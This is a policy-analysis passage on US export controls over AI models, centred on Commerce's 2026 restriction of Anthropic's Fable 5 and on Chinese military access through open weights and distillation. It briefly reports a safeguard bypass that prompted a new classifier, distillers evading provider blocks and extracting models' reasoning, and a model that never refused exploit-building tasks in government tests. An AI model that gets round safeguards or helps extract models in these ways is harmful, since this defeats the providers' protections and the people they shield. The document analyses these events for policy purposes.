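Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but called the worldwide scope "without precedent". The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Is-informed letters normally name risky customers or destinations. Just Security noted that Commerce has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular companies in China.

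A wider scope has some merit. Anthropic already prohibited access from within China, but an officer of a Chinese or Russian intelligence service could get around that by opening an account in Lyon under a false name. American officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House did not raise Chinese access to Mythos with the company. A rule against diversion has to cover some exports to other countries, because diverted exports usually pass through them.

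But if the possibility of a false name is enough to justify a restriction, the list of countries no longer limits which users of an internet service can be restricted. That possibility also doesn't explain the ban on Anthropic's own foreign engineers, such as a Canadian working in San Francisco, because the company knows who they are. A letter that barred users in the ten countries and required identity checks elsewhere would have fitted the section much better.

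Commerce may have cited both provisions because each covers a gap in the other. The emerging-technology power isn't limited to ten countries, so it could support a worldwide requirement, but only if access to a model is an export of technology. Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is an emerging technology, but only for particular countries. The order looks too broad for its legal basis, though a court might have upheld part of it.

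The directive's scope also caused diplomatic problems. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### Legion's lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, and it said it had lost the tool at the center of its development. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its complaint, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

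Legion asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, as reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That alone would not have won the case, since section 744.22 also applies to items that have no export classification. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. This argument would have been difficult to make because the protection is in the sanctions statute and the export regulations have no equivalent.

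No court decided any of these questions. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on June 18. They asked 12 questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) and requested answers by June 26. They wanted to know the factual basis for finding a military-intelligence risk, who had done the technical evaluations, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology.

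At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Unlike some license decisions, is-informed letters don't require formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. Skipping the review is easier to defend than the theory about access, because the statute mentions informing a person as one way to impose an interim control. It also meant that the Defense Department had no formal role in a decision about foreign military intelligence.

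Kessler declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. It isn't public whether CAISI had tested the Amazon technique before Lutnick signed the letter.

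### How the control ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

Commerce thus released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, first. That order makes sense as an end-user control, because Commerce had a list of Mythos 5's intended users and could never have one for Fable 5. If it had ranked the models by what a user could do with them, it would have released Fable 5 first.

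Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior in the Amazon report. It works in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the technique still worked one time in a hundred and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors for misuse, which should catch some people who keep trying.

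CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment helped Anthropic's case for lifting the control, but it makes the original decision harder to explain because it covers the safeguards in place on June 12. Commerce may have wanted the known gap closed however strong the other safeguards were, or it may have acted before asking its own testers.

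On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Legion's lawyers listed the commitments that the withdrawal letter attributes to Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

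The letter contains no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public. Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for testing.

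None of the three commitments in the letter involves verifying customers' identities. If Commerce had mainly worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would sign up, one would expect at least that. The conditions fit a safety dispute about jailbreaks better than the military-intelligence rule the department had cited.

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, raises an old objection to export controls on software, that they work only where physical chokepoints exist. This is a good objection for published weights, but a hosted model has a chokepoint because it runs on servers the developer controls. Anthropic shut this model down within hours, but Commerce could not shut out only the people it was worried about.

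### Since June

No second letter restricting an AI model appears to have become public by early December 2026. One may still have been sent, since BIS sends such letters privately and the public learned of the June letter only because Anthropic announced it. A letter about an unreleased model might be easier to hide than one about a model that millions of people use.

The government has also secured restrictions without a letter. At its request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. What happened to Fable 5 gives companies a strong reason to agree to such requests. According to S&P Global, Kessler said at the July hearing that developers were now aware that BIS could restrict their models if they ignored the executive order's voluntary process.

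Mayer Brown suggested a more orderly alternative, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in the 0Y521 series, the temporary category it once used for geospatial software. Every developer would then know the threshold. BIS did not do this in its November rule on remote access.

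## Evidence on whether the controls keep AI from foreign militaries

No foreign military is publicly known to have obtained the closed weights of a leading American model. The documented cases instead involve open weights, commercial models from the military's own country, and answers from American models. Most concern China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which posts many of its purchase requests online and whose scientists publish papers.

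A paper can show that researchers built something, and a purchase request can show that a military unit wanted something. A contract award is stronger evidence, because a supplier has agreed to deliver. But outsiders can't tell from a contract whether soldiers use the product or if it works. The most secret projects are probably missing from all three kinds of record.

### ChatBIT

In a June 2024 paper, six researchers from three Chinese institutions described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had based on Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 13B. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The team fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*.

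This would have taken little compute. If each record had 500 tokens, one pass through all the records would take 6 × 1.3 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^7 = 3.9 × 10^18 operations. One advanced chip running at the speed assumed earlier could finish in under three hours.

Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company said the PLA had no authorization to use Llama. Neither made a practical difference, because the researchers already had the file. 4E091 would not have helped either, because it exempted published weights and Llama 2 13B was below its compute threshold. Meta trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/640 of the threshold.

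Two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 for a task closer to combat, "the training of airborne electronic warfare interference strategies", according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Both papers are good evidence that American open weights reach Chinese military researchers, but weak evidence that the PLA gained much, because Llama 2 was not a leading model even in 2024.

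### What the PLA asks for

By 2025, PLA units were mostly asking for Chinese models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, searched a PLA procurement platform and found dozens of notices for DeepSeek-based tools from the previous six months. About 25,000 notices appear on the platform each day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred such notices would be one in 45,000. Most of the others presumably have nothing to do with AI, but the small share is still a reason to doubt that DeepSeek is already in use across the PLA.

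In its own count that autumn, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025).

McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, drew on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from three years. Their examples include:

- a system using DeepSeek for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison (August 2025);
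- a DeepSeek-enabled command system for groups of uncrewed vehicles;
- a cyber range, or practice network, in Anhui Province with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" (March 2025);
- a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

In November 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives added more records. According to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA wanted to run models from the Chinese company Zhipu on an office network as early as October 2024, and in January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. It also looked at Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models for writing software on isolated networks (*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns*, 2026).

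The committees also cited a July 10 notice for a DeepSeek cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from March 2025. The two references may describe stages of one project, so adding up the studies' examples could count it twice. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, 338 of which won more than one. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that nearly three-quarters of those 338 had no state ownership ties. An American exporter who screens for military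 end users by checking only for state arms companies would therefore miss most of these repeat winners.

### Does it work?

PLA researchers favor DeepSeek's models partly because the models run on modest Chinese chips. Engineers at China's National University of Defense Technology have written that the models could combine radar, satellite and drone data for electronic warfare. The head of the technology committee at a fighter aircraft design institute said his team was already using DeepSeek in its research.

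Others in the same system have doubts. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army academy who consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones. The lighter V3 reasons less well and sometimes produces unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defense institutes also complained that tests used samples too small to support confident conclusions.

These doubts are more informative than the praise, because an engineer who wants funding has a reason to call a model a breakthrough and less reason to admit that it picks bad targets. The papers support only the conclusion that the PLA is trying language models for many kinds of work and, by late 2025, had not settled which kinds they were reliable enough for.

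### Does DeepSeek itself help the military?

American officials have alleged more than the procurement records show. A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, beyond making its models public. The official published no evidence for this. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that DeepSeek was "now integrated into" PLA systems in a letter quoted in the committee's *NVIDIA Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army*. He added that the American chipmaker Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support.

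DeepSeek and China's defense ministry did not respond when Reuters asked them about military use in October 2025.

There is good evidence that PLA units want DeepSeek's models, but the public evidence that DeepSeek helps them is weak, because any contractor can download the weights and build a product without contacting the company. In Cheung and Lau's study, private firms won most of the contracts for tools based on its models. The same caution should apply here as with ChatBIT, which nobody takes to mean that Meta was working for the PLA.

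There is somewhat more evidence on Zhipu. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

### Learning from American answers

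Militaries can also gain access to American technology through distillation. Reuters found that PLA-linked researchers use the technique widely, based on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including over 60 papers that the Jamestown Foundation's Sunny Cheung had analyzed. In one 2025 paper, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, used GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work on classified code inside military networks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

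Some of the examples in that review may not involve an American model. The National University of Defense Technology distilled an image model to fit on a drone, and the Academy of Military Science did something similar for recognizing targets at sea. In both cases the large "teacher" model could have been Chinese. Distillation is an ordinary way to shrink a model, so its use in a military paper doesn't prove that the teacher model came from the United States.

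The American government's main accusation is against companies. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's newer name) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

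The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one path, the companies' software switched to another. The companies also got the models to write out their reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer alone.

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot had denied in July that it built Kimi K3 through distillation.

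The advisory names specific models and methods but includes none of the underlying data, and some of its dates are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September of that year. DeepSeek may have used those two models to train later versions of V3, but then the stated period is wrong.

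The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then again from July 1, and Moonshot was denying the accusation by late July. Fable's answers could therefore have shaped only the last stages of training, though those stages matter a lot for skills such as programming.

### Why a control on weights doesn't stop distillation

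A company can distill Claude using only the model's answers, without receiving the weights that 4E091 covered. The distillation could therefore have happened while the entry was in force.

A control on access would fit the problem better but might not achieve much. Anthropic already refuses to sell to China and to companies under Chinese control, and the transfer stations exist to get around such refusals. Distillers could use them to get around a license requirement too. The June directive cut off everyone who was distilling Fable 5, but only because Anthropic switched the model off for all its customers.

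The agencies recommended technical measures instead. They advised providers to watch for signs of distillation, such as a new account that immediately runs at its usage limit, and to share their findings with each other. They also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web criticized this because a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

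### How much does distillation matter?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports both views. The security executive Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted by Just Security, called distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress.

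The amounts of data give some support to both sides. If a company collected ten billion tokens of American answers and trained its model on 15 trillion tokens in all, the answers would make up less than 0.1 percent of the data. The model must have learned most of its general knowledge from the rest. But developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach a model to reason and write software. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and trained Qwen further on the resulting 10,750 examples.

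White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last, because American companies will get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is plausible for a lab that needs fresh answers from each new American model, but better detection would not remove skills a model has already learned.

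Testing the official's claim that distillation is the main reason would require a comparison that nobody has published, such as the same Chinese model trained with and without answers from American models. Without one, the evidence supports little more than calling distillation "an important factor." An army may need much less than a lab that wants to match Anthropic. Unit 96941 wanted a model for understanding code on a closed network, and GPT-3.5, already old by 2025, was good enough to help build it.

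### Evidence that the chip controls bite

The clearest effect of American export controls is on computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers at about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Both teams attribute much of the gap to export controls.

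Chinese developers describe the same shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In its late 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that its model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it. A company has some reason to exaggerate such obstacles, since they make its results look more impressive, but the satellite images are evidence independent of DeepSeek's claims.

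McFaul and Bresnick argue that because the PLA uses models from commercial labs, anything that slows the labs, such as this shortage, should eventually slow the PLA. The argument is sound but limited, because the delay may be short. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that, according to an American AI developer, Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely. Government testers separately called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

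Five months still helps a defender who uses the time to repair software, but it would matter much less for a weapon that takes ten years to develop.

The shortage also affects military units much less directly than it affects the labs. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. At 40 percent of their top speed, sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to reach 10^26 operations. But two of them can hold a model with 70 billion parameters, so sixteen are plenty for running and fine-tuning one. (DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model at the time was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The laboratory was therefore probably asking for American open weights under a Chinese name.)

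Small purchases like this are hard to stop. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The buyers used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies. If each chip were as fast as an H100, the 56 chips would need about seven and a half hours to train the tank-recognition model described earlier.

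McFaul and Bresnick say they can't estimate from their documents how many American chips the PLA uses. Many PLA requests call for domestic technology, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The request for H100s shows that at least some units were willing to try using them.

### What happened when the government enforced the rules

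Zhipu is the best available test of the Entity List. BIS added the company in January 2025, citing its role in China's military modernization. Suppliers have since needed a license to send it anything subject to the EAR. Zhipu reportedly turned to Huawei's chips for training, and 20 months later it had the most cyber-capable open-weight model the government had tested.

The listing may have made this slower and more expensive for Zhipu, but it didn't stop the company. It apparently didn't cut off Zhipu's access to American models either. The September advisory accuses Zhipu of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and taking data from Claude Opus models by mid-2026, well after the listing. Under the old cloud opinions, a subscription is not an export, so the strictest license requirement might not have applied to what Zhipu took.

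In the best-known criminal case about AI secrets, the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The charges didn't depend on export law. They show that prosecutors can act against an insider, but they came after the information had left Google, and the alleged recipients were not military units.

### Which routes the controls reach

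4E091 would have closed none of the routes that armed forces are known to have used.

| Route to a model | Known military case | Would 4E091 have applied? | What the end-use rules reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying closed American weights | None public | Yes | Sales to military intelligence and listed companies; others if BIS sends a letter |
| Stealing closed American weights | None public | Yes, but a thief would ignore it | Exports to the same recipients, usually after the fact |
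| Downloading American open weights | ChatBIT | No | American help for military intelligence |
| Using Chinese models | DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM in PLA notices | No | American chips and American help |
| Training on American models' answers | Unit 96941 | No | Services that a provider knowingly gives military intelligence |

The column of known cases lists no sales of weights to China, but American labs weren't selling their best weights to anyone there, so there would have been none with or without a license requirement. The column also lists no thefts, which is less reassuring because an intelligence service that succeeded in stealing weights would keep it secret.

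As written, the end-use rules cover more of these routes. Section 744.6, for example, covers military intelligence units such as Unit 96941. But OpenAI would have violated the rule only if it had known who the user was, and nothing suggests that it did. Reuters learned of the unit's work from a paper that the unit's researchers had published.

Unlike the other controls, those on chips have a measurable effect on Chinese labs, and through those labs probably some effect on the PLA. None of these rules cover a PLA contractor that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on Huawei chips without American help.

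### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what the PLA would have today if the United States had never imposed these controls. For 4E091, even a before-and-after comparison is impossible because BIS never enforced it. The chip controls have applied since October 2022, but their effect is hard to isolate because over the same years China subsidized its own chip industry, Washington changed the rules several times, and developers everywhere learned to train models with less compute.

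People who disagree about the controls can cite the same facts. One reader will see a strong model from Zhipu as a failure of the Entity List, while another will say the model would have been stronger, or arrived sooner, with unlimited American chips. Moolenaar's committee treats PLA interest in DeepSeek as a reason for tighter controls, but a critic could treat it as proof that the existing ones came too late.

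It will be hard to tell whether the rule on rented chips slows Chinese labs. Existing data centers have until mid-February 2027 to comply, and if the labs release models more slowly after that, the cause may be the rule or American companies' efforts to cut off distillation over the same period. Slower releases from Moonshot also wouldn't show how much worse a PLA cyber unit does its work with last year's model.

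## Whether export controls can replace capability assessment

Testing AI models for military uses takes time, money and people with security clearances, so a government might prefer to rely on export controls. BIS has controlled lasers and gravity meters for decades without finding out how much each one would help a particular navy, and perhaps it could treat AI models the same way. The argument for this needs five premises:

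1. The law covers the models that matter.
2. The facts that trigger a license requirement are a good guide to how useful a model is to a military.
3. The officials who decide on licenses know what the model can do.
4. The people whom the law restricts are the people who pose the risk.
5. The controls keep up as models change.

If all five premises are true, no one can lawfully transfer a dangerous model to a dangerous user, and a separate testing program would add little. The premises don't have to hold without exception, since testing is also fallible.

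### Does the law cover the models that matter?

Export law is strongest on American companies' closed-weight models, which include the most capable models. Selling their weights to a foreign military-intelligence service requires a license, and BIS can extend this requirement to other buyers by letter. But the EAR do not cover published weights, and the known military cases involve open-weight models, Chinese models, and answers from American models.

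CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Zhipu (Z.ai) released that June. The government's testers downloaded the weights from the model-hosting site Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, and a foreign army could do the same. They found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Even a perfect control on Opus 4.6's weights would therefore have kept that level of skill from foreign armies for only about four months. The premise that export controls keep capable models from foreign armies is true only of the few best models, and only for a limited time.

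### Do the triggers track military capability?

Most export controls do not replace capability assessment. The threshold of 10^26 training operations missed most of the Claude models of 2026. China's ranking test would always cover ten models, however many are dangerous. The November rule on rented chips depends on where the customer is headquartered. Some entries on the Munitions List do better because they describe a military function, such as coordinating a swarm of drones.

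End-user rules don't need to track capability when the user is the GRU, which is dangerous with any model. A defender of export controls could extend this argument to end-user rules in general, but it doesn't help an official decide which models a mapping business in Shanghai may have, when the business might pass them on to an army a year later.

### Do licensing officials know what a model can do?

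Reviewers work mostly from documents about the item, the customer and the use, and so do the agencies that decide whether the arms regulations cover a product. The Commerce Department may have restricted Fable 5 before CAISI had tested the reported bypass.

The Defense Department's reviewers may know things that never become public. The President's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up secret tests of models' hacking ability, and the agencies that run them could pass the results to BIS, though the order doesn't mention BIS and names the Commerce Department only through NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. But officials who use those results are relying on capability assessment. This is the argument's main weakness, because its third premise can be true only if somebody does the testing that the controls were supposed to replace.

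### Do the controls restrict the right people?

Export controls restrict foreigners and the people who deal with them. An American citizen in Ohio can buy Heron's weights and use them to break into a hospital's network without violating export law. Hacking is a crime, and the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting hackers who use AI, but prosecution comes after the attack.

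The order also directs federal officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". This is sensible, since a small hospital can't hire experts to find the flaws in its software. It also means many more people will have accounts that someone could steal or misuse.

Export controls leave allies nearly as free as Americans to obtain models. The Oregon company can sell Heron to a German bank without a license, and authorized British and Australian companies can receive many military models under the AUKUS exemption. An employee in an allied country can still leak a model, and an allied army can still deploy one that doesn't work.

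American forces' use of a model at home involves no export. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* reports that the administration barred Anthropic from selling to the government in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Export law had no bearing on that dispute either. Chinese army experts complained that one of DeepSeek's models assigned targets too aggressively. An American unit with a similar model could have the same problem, and would want to discover it in a test before using the model in combat.

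Export controls are meant to address foreign threats, and the ten countries in the military-intelligence rule are a reasonable list of those. The controls don't stop domestic threats, but that is a problem only for someone who wants the controls to make testing unnecessary.

### Do they keep up?

Models can go from useless to useful at a task within months. Irregular, a security company, tests models on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved some of the tasks in early 2026, and by the summer Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also solved some.

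BIS can send an is-informed letter in a day, but the letter's value depends on the evidence behind it. General rules take longer. BIS needed 18 months just to remove 4E091 formally after announcing that it would.

The end-use rules will stay useful longest because they contain no numerical threshold that better training methods could make obsolete. The Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, for example, will still be a military-intelligence end user in 2030, whatever model it tries to buy.

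### What export controls do that tests can't

A license requirement based on the user applies to weak models as well as strong ones. ChatBIT's developers started from a small model that was already well behind the leading models, and Unit 96941 used answers from GPT-3.5. Any sensible test for dangerous capability would have cleared both models. If BIS restricted only high-scoring models, it would have to let an American company help a foreign intelligence service with any model that scored below the threshold.

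End-use rules also work when nobody has a valid test, which is the normal situation for military uses. A comparison of novices, like the one for biological weapons, would reveal little about a missile design bureau, which already employs hundreds of engineers. A useful study would measure how much time a model saves them, which would take a large group of missile engineers, several months and a realistic project. A government would be unlikely to publish the result. BIS can refuse to let the bureau buy a model without waiting for such a study.

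Even a good test of a model is weak evidence of how well a weapon system built around it will work. A tank-recognition network that is excellent on a drone with a good infrared camera might be useless on one with a cheap camera and a slow chip. Performance also depends on the soldiers' training and the enemy's decoys. The arms regulations avoid this difficulty by controlling the guidance system, the missile and the technical data directly, regardless of how good the model is.

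Export law also has penalties, which for a willful violation of the 2018 Act can reach a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. A test result doesn't restrain anyone by itself, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 didn't stop any downloads.

These are good reasons to keep the end-use rules independent of test scores. When the buyer's identity is enough to decide whether an export is allowed, officials don't need to know how capable the model is. The government needs testing when it wants to single out particular models, as it did with 4E091 and again with Fable 5.

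### What CAISI measures

CAISI is the main American body that publishes government tests of AI models. It has compared these Chinese models with American ones: DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI ran nine capability tests in four areas. They included these five, with scores in percent:

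| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
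| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve high school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

General knowledge predicted hacking ability poorly in these tests. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on the science questions but much worse at building attacks. Rankings differed even between the two hacking tests, with Mythos Preview first on one and GPT-5.5 first on the other.

CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack GLM-5.2 when it works as an agent, and how well it refuses dangerous requests. The model refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused during ten longer exploit-building tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The biology test measures how willingly and in how much detail a model answers, but not whether the answers are correct.

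CAISI compares models' overall ability using item response theory, a method from exam design. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i, each task *j* has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)). CAISI scales the abilities so that a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of success. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave that model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260 (CAISI, 2026). GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds, so it should solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving.

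In the DeepSeek evaluation, this score gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model could therefore gain points by getting better at school mathematics, and a specialized hacking model could score low overall. These are drawbacks to using the score as a license trigger, despite the appeal of a single number that a government already calculates.

CAISI also rated DeepSeek's V4 lower than DeepSeek did. V4 looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but it matched an eight-month-old one on CAISI's tests, some of which aren't public. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it couldn't have picked the ones where V4 did badly.

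CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together and looked only at hacking. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published preliminary results on July 23, so a government with the power to act on them would have had four days before that deadline. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

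The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a navy's network.

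### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The order deals with models before their release. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities", in consultation with other officials. After consulting several of those officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

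Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to CAISI for testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the earlier agreements with NIST did not require the results to be made public and did not include every leading company.

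The new system is even more secretive. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House met its August deadline for a framework but wouldn't disclose the contents. The order classifies the capability threshold but not the framework itself. When the group Protect Democracy sued for records, the government quickly sent 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

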